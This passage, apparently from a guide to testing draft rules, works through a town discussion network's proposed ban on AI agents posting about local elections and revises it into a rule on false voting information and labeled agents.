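5. Ask what operators and listeners would lose.

Suppose a town's discussion network drafts the rule "AI agents may not post about local elections, except for our own assistant." The aim is to keep people from missing their chance to vote because of false information. The evidence is that three covert agents posted the wrong polling date last year. Two residents made the same mistake, but no labeled agent did.

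| Fact changed | Outcome under the draft | Relevant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| A resident posts the wrong date | Allowed | No, because readers miss the vote either way |
| The network's own assistant posts it | Allowed | No, although staff may notice the error sooner |
| The outsider's agent supports the other candidate | Still barred | None needed, because the draft treats both sides alike |
| The feed promotes a resident's mistaken post | Allowed | No, although the remedy is to change the feed |

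The draft rule fails three of the four comparisons. It also fails the fourth step, because the network could prohibit false dates directly. At the fifth step, the network finds that the rule would silence a labeled agent that translates candidates' statements into Polish for about 200 residents.

A better version would read: "No account may post false information about how, when or where to vote, and our feed will not promote it. Any agent that posts about elections, including our own, must carry a label, have an operator known to us and link to the election office when it gives a date or place." This would allow the translation agent to stay while barring the covert agents. Agents would still face stricter requirements than residents, because one agent can repeat a wrong date to the whole town in an afternoon. If residents turn out to spread as many wrong dates as agents do, the network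 should require the link from everyone.
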